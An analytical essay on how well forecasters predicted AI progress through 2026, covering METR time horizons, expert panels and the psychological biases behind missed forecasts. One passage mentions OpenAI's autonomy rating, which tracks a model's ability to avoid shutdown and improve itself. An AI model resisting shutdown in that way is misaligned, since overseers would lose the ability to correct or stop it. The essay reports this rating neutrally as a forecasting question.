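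Within weeks METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative". She didn't take the 12 hours literally, since the confidence interval was so wide. She changed her mind because Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that were longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Her new guess for December was more than 100 hours, if METR could find a way to measure it.

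AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also reports that AI coding had improved faster than its forecasters expected over the previous three to five months. The author at Redwood Research had expected AI to manage tasks about four times as long as METR's figure when the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas, but by early 2026 the ratio seemed to be about 20.

Cotra also wondered whether the time horizon means much beyond a few weeks of work. A month-long project can be usefully divided among several people, unlike the repair of one small bug. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage the others and keep making progress on a project of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. But if it works even partly, the time horizon could rise much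 faster than it has in the past.

Cotra may have overreacted to two months of news, so only the reading at the end of December can show whether her January forecast was too low.

### Three growth rates from one starting point

A simple calculation shows how far the choice of growth rate determines such a forecast. Start from 4 hours 49 minutes, which is 4.82 hours, and continue for twelve months. If the time horizon doubles every $d$ months, it reaches

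$$H = 4.82 \text{ hours} \times 2^{12/d}$$

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Horizon after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original trend, from 2019 | about 16 hours |
| 4 months | the pace since mid-2024, as commonly quoted in 2026 | about 39 hours |
| 89 days | METR's re-estimate of January 2026, from 2024 | about 83 hours |

All three rates come from the same organisation's data on the same kind of task, yet the highest result is five times the lowest. Cotra's median of 24 hours implies a doubling every 5.2 months, which falls between the first two rates. Her range of 15 to 40 hours runs almost exactly from the first result to the second. Her March guess of a rise from 12 hours to 100 in ten months implies a doubling every 3.3 months.

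Someone who dismissed 83 hours as ridiculous and someone who trusted the seven-month trend could therefore both have forecast 16 hours. If that turns out too low, we can't tell from the size of the error which of them was influenced by how 83 hours sounded.

The fastest rate isn't necessarily the best one. In Fithian's statistical refit, tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty, so models crossed that range easily. All three rates were measured partly across it and may be too fast for longer tasks. Extrapolating from a short burst of growth can also produce absurd results. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at a pace that would multiply it by 85 in a year. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, calculates that if this continued, the company's revenue would match the world's present economic output in early 2028.

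The three results also don't measure how long a task AI can manage inside a company. Naam finds that the task length at which OpenAI's own agents succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than one would predict by extending METR's chart.

### Ten tasks for 2026

Cotra also forecast whether AI would manage ten particular tasks by the end of 2026. She gave about an 80% chance to each of five tasks and about a 20% chance to each of five harder ones. She graded these forecasts early, with the help of two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

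| Task | Her probability | Status on 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | done |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | done |
| Make a simple two-hour visual novel game from one paragraph | 80% | probably done |
| Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | 80% | close |
| Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | unclear |
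| Write a paper that a top mathematics journal could publish | 20% | ambiguous |
| Play the game Slay the Spire 2 like a top player | 20% | not done |
| Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | not done |
| Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as the best | 20% | not done |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | far from done |

AI progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the olympiad in July, and over the summer AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. She counted the journal forecast as beaten "in spirit", but it is still ambiguous because readers told her that AI agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper.

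Cotra judged that the milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the grades alone don't establish that. Her probabilities imply about four successes among the easier tasks and one among the harder ones by the end of December. In mid-August she had two clear successes, one probable success and one ambiguous result, so she could still finish the year with the number she expected. She also notes that she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

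### What the LEAP panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has surveyed a larger and more varied group since June 2025. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes more than 300 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In the first three rounds, the public expected slower progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons and faster progress in 21%. Experts and superforecasters usually agreed, and where they didn't, the experts tended to expect faster progress.

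In its November and December 2025 round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the round closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

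That is right under the question's rules, because the final answer can't be lower than 33%. But the score is weak evidence of ability. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, only two fewer than GPT-5.2. A model with a true success rate of 20% would solve five or more of the 15 about one time in six. The publishers also replace the problems regularly, and the question counts the best score on any set, so one lucky result can raise the final answer.

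The panel's forecasts of the time horizon are more informative. The table comes from the round of 20 April to 11 May 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which AI succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

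The record when the round opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was above the public's median forecast for December and within 25 minutes of the other two medians.

Growth from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours at the end of December is 1.18 doublings in 8.4 months, or one every 7.1 months. The median expert's answer therefore matched METR's original trend almost exactly. A four-month doubling time would have given 6.4 hours. The experts' answer for eight-hour tasks implies much slower growth. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes 1.23 doublings, and if that takes until 2030, each doubling takes at least two and a half years. The two medians may come from different experts, but as a group they expected the trend to continue for eight months and then slow sharply.

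Superforecasters expected the eight-hour mark two years earlier than the experts did, but in FRI's 2022 tournament they had expected less from AI than the experts. Neither group now looks consistently more cautious.

Both groups had raised their expectations since the summer of 2025. FRI had asked them how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

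FRI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If so, the median year was 2050. Together, these forecasts imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. Half of AI Digest's respondents expected HLMI, a more demanding standard, by 2030, so how an organiser recruits forecasters can change the answer by decades.

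In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of the seven, so if the proof that Zvi reported in November holds up, it would settle the question 14 years early. The 60% forecast wouldn't then count as an underestimate, because it rated the event more likely than not. A 30% forecast would score 1.20 on the log scale, worse than the 0.69 for a coin toss.

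### The scenario question

FRI's most quoted number had a different problem. The first round described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and FRI reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But the panellists had estimated what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

Yarrow Bouchard pointed out the discrepancy in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (Bouchard, 2025). A share of votes is not a probability. For example, if someone asks you what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted, a sensible answer is close to 0 or 100, however unsure you are about the eruption.

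The difference can be large, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out. Suppose a panellist believes that rapid progress has probability $p$. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should expect is

$$s = 0.9p + 0.2(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 23%, then $s$ is about 36%. Under the other reading of the question, an answer of 23% would mean she gives rapid progress a probability of only about 4%. Nobody knows which question the panellists thought they were answering, and at least one superforecaster admitted he had misread it.

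FRI corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The researchers defended the design on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but FRI can still score the forecasts by counting votes. They also argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. Both points are fair, but the 23% isn't evidence that experts overestimate or underestimate AI.

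Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was too fast to serve as a minimum. It included AI that can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours, and robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Metaculus users expected a reliable household robot in mid-2032, after the scenario's deadline. One FRI author replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. By early 2026 the programming part looked nearly right, at least on METR's test tasks, where Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. Because the scenario combines programming and housework, judging it as a whole hides how differently the two are progressing.

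### When the dates moved later

In the autumn of 2025, many specialists moved their forecasts for AGI later. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, recalls that the public saw GPT-5 as a flop, although it fit the existing trend, and that users found AI agents too unreliable for real work. He researched an episode on why experts' timelines had grown longer, but opinion had reversed by the time he published it.

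The programmer Andrej Karpathy publicly made the same reversal. In October 2025 he called AI agents "slop" and said it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later, after Claude Opus 4.5 had come out and he had tried newer agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin could find no progress on the obstacles that sceptics had named that autumn, such as models' inability to keep learning after training. As far as he could tell, developers had simply used more data and computing power, and the models had become reliable enough to finish long jobs.

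Forecast dates moved later one season and earlier the next. A steady sense of absurdity doesn't seem to explain these swings, since it should keep dates too late and let them move only earlier as evidence arrives. The swings are at least compatible with Joe Carlsmith's rule that people with consistent beliefs shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change of mind. They may also mean that people were reacting to the latest product release. Over the same period, Epoch AI's index of about 40 benchmarks rose at a fairly constant rate.

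### Questions still open in December 2026

Most of the forecasts for 2026 resolve on 31 December or when figures for that month appear.

| Question for the end of 2026 | Median forecast | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon | 24 hours (Cotra) | at least 16 hours in May |
| Longest 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts) | 3 hours 6 minutes in May |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, hard section | 14% (LEAP experts) | at least 33%, so already an underestimate |
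| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion (Cotra) | two of the three were heading for over $200 billion in July |
| Epoch AI's capabilities index | 169 (Cotra) | 154 in January |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 2% (Cotra) | 1% in December 2025 |

The revenue forecast is the one most likely to be far off. In July Wiblin expected OpenAI and Anthropic alone to pass $200 billion by the end of the year, nearly twice Cotra's median for all three companies, though she did give a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. AI Digest also ran a new survey on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. It closed on 25 January 2026, and its results will follow after the year ends.

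The result on time horizons will depend on how METR measures them. METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, Newsroom America reports. Cotra had expected METR to need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour time horizon, and accepted that adding them would change the mix of tasks. A measurement using the new tasks can show whether her forecast was right, but it won't be strictly comparable with the 4 hours 49 minutes she started from.

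Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would take over AI research almost entirely by the end of 2026. Her test is whether the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and have its progress slow by less than a quarter. The best evidence comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic between August and October, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions were still the exception, so AI is very unlikely to pass Cotra's test by 31 December.

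The same investigation found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which surprised the investigators, according to thezvi. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it has little confidence in that figure. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR also warns that its estimate rests on tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

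## Why the forecasts missed

Forecasters have underestimated AI on benchmark scores, hacking contests and company revenue, and overestimated it on folding laundry and driverless cars. Absurdity bias, the distrust of ideas that sound strange, could explain some of the underestimates, but so could other errors psychologists have described. One is misjudging percentage growth, which should cause the largest underestimates where growth is fastest, even if the forecast sounds ordinary. Absurdity bias should instead cause the largest ones where the forecast sounds strangest, even if growth is slow.

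### Misjudging percentage growth

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue an imaginary pollution index that ran 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years later the index should be near 22,000. A later paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, gives a formula for how people actually continue such a series. If the true series multiplies by $e^{b}$ each year, people in effect multiply by

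$$\alpha e^{\beta b}$$

where $\alpha$ is 1 or slightly more and $\beta$ is typically below 0.2. For the pollution index, $b$ is 1. Someone with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ therefore multiplies by 1.22 a year instead of 2.72, and after five years expects

$$148 \times (e^{0.2})^5 \approx 402$$

That is under 2% of the right answer, and even less than 613, which is what you get by adding the last annual rise, 93, five more times. The right answer is slightly uncertain because the numbers are rounded. Extending the ratio between the last two numbers gives about 20,900, and using the first and last gives about 19,300. But no way of handling the rounding gives a figure near 400.

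*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* compares the pollution series with its mirror image, which falls from 22,026 to 403 in five years and should reach 3 five years after that. According to the paper, many readers will find the first prediction much harder to believe than the second, though both follow from the same rule. A pollution index doesn't sound like science fiction, so fast growth can apparently make a forecast hard to believe even when its subject is ordinary. People who call an AI forecast absurd may likewise be reacting to the growth rate rather than to the technology it describes.

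The bias also appears in decisions about people's own money. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that more biased households borrow more and save less than otherwise similar ones. Suppose someone pays for a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments of $100. The extra $200 looks like 20% interest, but the annual rate is about 35% because the buyer owes less every month. People who make such mistakes with their own money may make similar ones about AI, even with a modest tournament prize at stake.

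How the growth is described makes a large difference. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports an experiment on the spread of a disease in which one group was told the daily growth rate and the other was told the doubling time. Between 102 and 116 people answered each question.

| Speed of spread | What people learned | Share who showed the bias | Median answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
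| Slower | grows 9% a day | 65% | 5,000 | 12,923 |
| Slower | doubles every 8 days | 41% | 15,000 | 13,105 |
| Faster | grows 26% a day | 90% | 15,000 | 999,253 |
| Faster | doubles every 3 days | 67% | 256,000 | 997,376 |

For the faster disease, the median answer was 1.5% of the correct figure when people were given a growth rate and about a quarter of it when they were given a doubling time. People did worst when asked what difference it would make to slow the disease from the faster rate to the slower one, and 94% of those given growth rates showed the bias. METR reports its trend as a doubling time, which is the more helpful format. But forecasters in 2026 also had to work out the effect of a change in the rate, because the doubling time had fallen from about seven months to about four.

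People can also misjudge growth that has already happened. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the total number of coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. People do much better with straight lines. The 521 people tested in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) extended linear trends precisely and with little bias. Exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so such a graph ought to help readers who understand the axis.

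Forecasters can avoid the bias by doing the calculation, and the LEAP panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon allow a rough check on whether people did. GPT-5 scored 25 minutes in August 2025, and the record was 1.5 hours when the panel's spring round opened about eight months later, in April 2026. Over the eight months to December, adding the same number of minutes again would bring the record to about 2.6 hours, while multiplying by the same factor would bring it to 5.4 hours. The median forecast was 3 hours among the public and 3.4 among experts, so both look closer to linear growth than to constant percentage growth.

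But that result depends on GPT-5's 80% time horizon being 25 minutes. METR's January revision raised the model's 50% time horizon by more than half. If the 80% figure rose in proportion, to about 39 minutes, then constant percentage growth gives only about 3.5 hours for December, and the experts show no sign of the bias.

Exponential growth bias also can't explain some of the largest misses. A benchmark score can't keep growing by a constant percentage, because the maximum is 100%. The best score on the mathematics benchmark MATH jumped from 6.9% to 50.3% in under a year, and the forecasters who failed to foresee this had no exponential trend to misread.

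### Expecting too little change

People underestimate how much they themselves will change. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published surveys of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Young, middle-aged and older people all thought they had changed a lot in the past decade but would change relatively little in the next. The researchers named this the end-of-history illusion (summary reprinted in Bellemare 2013, *Chronocentrism and the “End of History” Illusion*).

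SciTechDaily's *People Underestimate How Much They’ll Change in the Future* (2013) describes a test in which some participants said what they would pay to see their present favourite band in ten years. Others said what they would pay to see their favourite band of ten years earlier play the following week. The first group offered 61% more, as if their tastes would last much longer than other people's had.

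If forecasters had the same illusion about technology, they would accept that AI had advanced quickly and still expect it to slow down soon. The LEAP experts' forecasts fit this pattern, since they continued METR's original trend for eight months and then slowed sharply. But the experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as the rising cost of training. The psychologist Leaf Van Boven also told SciTechDaily that people don't have this illusion about others. That makes it doubtful that they have it about machines.

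Bellemare, an economist, connects the illusion with chronocentrism, the conceit that one's own generation stands at the turning point of history, and warns against believing that "this time it's different". Applied to AI, that conceit would make people expect too much rather than too little.

Status-quo thinking is a closer candidate because it concerns technology. In *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, Smiley and Fisher (2022) ran four studies with 2,454 workers recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk's American marketplace. In three of the studies, people's age when a technology was invented strongly predicted their attitude to it, and they preferred technologies invented before their earliest memories. The first study was a randomised experiment. Participants read about aerogel, a real but obscure lightweight material, and were told it was invented either 15 years before or 15 years after their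 birth. Those who believed it was older than they were rated its effect on society more favourably.

The effect in that experiment was small, with the groups differing by 0.25 standard deviations. Wu repeated the experiment with 396 people in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)* (2025) and found a difference of 0.10 in the same direction, which chance could easily produce ($p = 0.327$). Her result doesn't rule out the original one. With about 200 people in each group, a real effect of 0.25 would reach statistical significance only about 70% of the time, and her range of plausible values, −0.10 to 0.30, includes 0.25.

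We couldn't infer much about forecasts from even a solid effect on attitudes, because people can dislike a technology and still expect it to advance quickly. As a group, the AI Digest respondents took the dangers of AI seriously and also expected fast progress.

None of these experiments asked people how likely an advance in AI was, or varied how much a forecast sounded like science fiction. A test comparing plain and sci-fi-sounding wordings of the same AI forecast would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, and more than 3,000 for an effect of 0.10.

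### The reasons forecasters gave

A few dozen respondents to the AI Digest survey explained their forecasts in writing, and an analyst at Epoch AI read the explanations after the year had ended. The median forecast for Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, was 20 points too low, and he guessed that two kinds of reasoning were to blame. Some respondents said only that the tasks were hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

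The remark about difficulty is ambiguous. Hacking contests for professionals are hard, but the analyst couldn't see how people had turned "hard" into a number. Someone who sets aside a measured trend for a general impression is making the kind of mistake Yudkowsky described. "This is hard" may sometimes be a more respectable way to write "I can't imagine it", but we can't tell from the explanations.

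The argument about publicity is easier to assess, because some forecasters argued the opposite about SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software faults. They expected rapid gains because companies compete for high scores and announce them prominently. They added that reasoning models suit such tasks, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start to climb. The median forecast was 7 points too high, whereas forecasts were too low on the question where respondents thought companies would hide their scores. An exaggerated belief in these incentives could explain both errors, but a sense of absurdity could explain only the low forecasts.

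The revenue forecasts are the clearest evidence against both absurdity and exponential growth bias as explanations for the misses. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine mentioned annualised revenue, only two had clearly misread the question as asking for the full year's total, and the rest were vague. Many respondents seemed to expect revenue to grow two- or three-fold in a year, so they were thinking in multiples, which is the right way to extend percentage growth. But the multiple they used was too small, even after correcting the outdated starting figure.

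Forecasters made a different kind of error about OpenAI's risk ratings. The survey asked whether the company would raise its rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high". A model would qualify if it could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many forecasters doubted both. Epoch AI thinks they were right about the first, but GPT-5.2 seems to have achieved the second. Epoch AI cites another study in which both superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated the same kind of help.

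Some respondents put in very little effort. A few forecast an average score on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, that was higher than the maximum possible, about 1.82. Some who gave low forecasts explained that their number was a naive guess. For public concern about AI, the analyst suspected that many people had just picked a round number such as 1% or 2%.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that LEAP participants wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts in the first three rounds, more than 600,000 of them by experts and superforecasters. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. One expert compared AI with the printing press and the Industrial Revolution, and based a high forecast on the amount of investment and the competition for talent. Another wrote that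 predicting the date of a breakthrough is "notoriously difficult", and gave wide ranges for that reason.

A third expert came closest to the argument from strangeness, but was torn between two stories. In one, companies have overhyped AI and will run out of good training data. In the other, people are in a "delusional, pre-Copernican state" and cling to the idea that intelligence belongs only to humans. This expert had considered that people may reject machine intelligence because it conflicts with their view of the world, and was still unsure what to forecast.

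Murphy and colleagues chose such quotations to illustrate the range of views, so they can't show how common each reason was. The panel's incentives also affect what people write, because human and AI judges award prizes for the best explanations, and one that says a forecast sounds silly is unlikely to win. A participant may reject a forecast on instinct and then look for a respectable argument. The explanations can therefore show that people had other reasons without ruling out that strangeness played a part.

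The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has the same limitation, since it paid people for persuasive explanations. Its superforecasters probably gave a low forecast for MATH simply because they had missed the news about Minerva.

### Old numbers in a fast-moving field

When a quantity grows quickly, forecasters often start from an out-of-date figure, sometimes because they missed recent news. AI Digest gave its respondents a Cybench record and a revenue total that were both too low. According to Epoch AI, some early respondents also reasoned from a SWE-bench score of 55% when OpenAI's o3 had raised the record to about 72%.

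The same thing happened to the LEAP panel, which forecast the share of American working hours that would involve help from generative AI. The survey listed 2% as the latest figure, but a later version of the underlying paper gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030, which is nine times the survey's figure but only a little over four times the revised one. If experts had arrived at their forecast by multiplying the latest figure by nine, the revised figure would have led them to forecast about 37%.

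The size of such errors is easy to work out. If a quantity doubles every $d$ months and the starting figure is $L$ months old, a forecaster who treats it as current will end up too low by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}$$

If a quantity doubles every four months, a forecaster who treats a three-month-old figure as current will guess too low by a factor of about 1.7, even with exactly the right growth rate. For a quantity that doubles every ten years, the same delay causes an error of less than 2%. Old figures therefore tend to produce underestimates wherever progress is fast, whether or not the question sounds strange.

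Outdated starting figures can't be the whole explanation, because correcting them closes only about half the gap on Cybench and less than half on revenue. They also can't explain the overestimate on SWE-bench, where the group's forecast was too high even though some people started from figures that were too low. But survey organisers can easily fix this problem by updating the figures they show, without measuring how absurd forecasts sound to people.

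### Strange questions and dull ones

If people underestimate AI progress because forecasts of it sound like science fiction, they should have underestimated it most on the questions that sound most like science fiction. The AI Digest survey allows a rough comparison, because the same people answered both strange and ordinary-sounding questions about the same year. The table shows the median respondent's predicted change as a percentage of the actual change, both measured from the starting figures on the survey form. A number below 100% is an underestimate.

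| Question | Expected change as a share of the actual change |
|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | 44% |
| Cybench, tasks from hacking contests | 57% |
| OSWorld, simple jobs on a computer | 74% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems | 94% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 98% |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in software | 127% |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | roughly 700% |

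The largest shortfall was on revenue, probably the dullest question in the survey, while the much stranger-sounding question about FrontierMath had almost none.

The overall figure for FrontierMath hides some evidence for absurdity bias, though. People who answered before OpenAI announced o3's score expected less than a quarter of the change that happened, a worse shortfall than the whole group's on revenue. Those who answered after the announcement guessed too high. Absurdity bias could explain the difference if solving such problems seemed fantastic until a machine did it, but so could the second group's much better starting figure. We would expect the same jump in the forecasts under either explanation.

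The 2022 tournament also gives some support to the idea that people underestimate advances that sound strange. Of the four AI results, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably sounded the most extraordinary, and both superforecasters and domain experts gave it their lowest probability. But it was also the hardest of the four tasks for AI in 2022. Advances that sound strange are usually ones that AI is far from achieving, so the low probability could reflect either the strangeness or the difficulty.

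Cases in which an outcome's strangeness doesn't match its difficulty are more useful. OpenAI's rating for model autonomy covered a model's ability to avoid being shut down and to improve itself, which is a common film plot. Yet the median respondent gave a 65% chance that the rating would rise, higher than for any of the other three categories, and it did. Forecasters in the tournament also overestimated carbon capture, another futuristic technology, which suggests that people don't always underestimate progress that sounds like science fiction.

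Putting some of the clearest cases side by side gives examples of every combination.

| | Forecasters expected too little | Forecasters expected too much |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds strange | a machine winning olympiad gold; FrontierMath before o3 | direct air capture of carbon dioxide |
| Sounds dull | AI companies' revenue; how well models predict the next word | folding laundry; public concern about technology |

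Nobody asked a sample of people to rate these topics, so the sorting is subjective. Some people might call a laundry-folding robot strange, which would move it to the upper row and further weaken the argument from strangeness. There are also too few cases, from too many different groups of forecasters, to measure a tendency. Strangeness could still lower people's forecasts a little on every question while larger errors hide the effect.

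The table rules out the simple version of the claim, that strangeness is the main reason a forecast falls short. Testing a weaker version would require comparing quantities that grow at the same rate and are equally hard to improve. If forecasters can miss nearly half of an ordinary company's revenue in one year, a shortfall of the same size in forecasts of how well a machine does mathematics doesn't need a special explanation.

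### Why surprises may teach little

People who underestimate an advance can learn from their mistake only if they notice how wrong they were. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the standard experiment on this, from 1975. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some students also read a final sentence saying which outcome had occurred. Fischhoff chose that outcome at random, so three of every four groups given an outcome were told a false one.

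The extra sentence raised the probability students gave the reported outcome in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Students who didn't know how the war ended gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The sentence also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won thought it mattered much more that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

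On average, the sentence roughly doubled the odds people gave an outcome, with a larger effect on outcomes that had seemed improbable. Suppose this happens to someone who would have given an advance in AI a 10% chance. The odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9, so after the event they feel that they would have said about 18%. Their penalty on the log score falls from 2.30 to 1.70, so their mistake seems smaller to them than it was.

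In two further experiments, Fischhoff found that people were largely unaware of this effect. They overestimated what they would have known without the answer, and what other people had known. The second result is a problem for anyone who explains old forecasts by absurdity bias, because once we know that ChatGPT arrived in 2022, we tend to think the forecasters of 2021 had clearer signs of it than they did. Their failure then seems to need a psychological explanation, when they may just have had little evidence.

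FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the experiment. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 people, and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 failed to replicate the result. Chen's team also successfully repeated a related 1977 experiment on how surprising research results seem, with 608 people and an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. The bias probably exists, but the two failures are a reason not to rely on the exact doubling of the odds.

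*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) explains that people with hindsight bias don't realise how much an event has taught them, and also underestimate how much they still have to learn. In the extreme, people who think nothing in the past surprised them will be surprised often in the future. A forecaster who remembers half expecting GPT-4 has no reason to widen the range of their next forecast.

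The AI effect could also lead people to underestimate AI progress. It is the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Some founders of AI had expected chess to explain all intelligence, but after Deep Blue won, it was easier to call chess a matter of fast calculation. Someone who reacts this way to every advance can admit that each one was a surprise and still believe that machines are as far from intelligence as ever.

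Sometimes that reaction is justified. Deep Blue couldn't hold a conversation or recognise a face, so its victory showed that chess needs less general ability than many people had supposed. Changing one's mind about what a task requires is learning from the result. It becomes an excuse only when someone downgrades every task once a machine succeeds at it and never names one that would count. Writing down the test in advance prevents this, just as recording a probability beforehand prevents hindsight bias from altering it.

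People sometimes learn from missed forecasts. After results on the MATH benchmark surprised forecasters, Jacob Steinhardt's forecast for the following year was close to the outcome. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, AI researchers moved their predicted date for high-level machine intelligence much earlier, though they hardly changed their dates for particular tasks.
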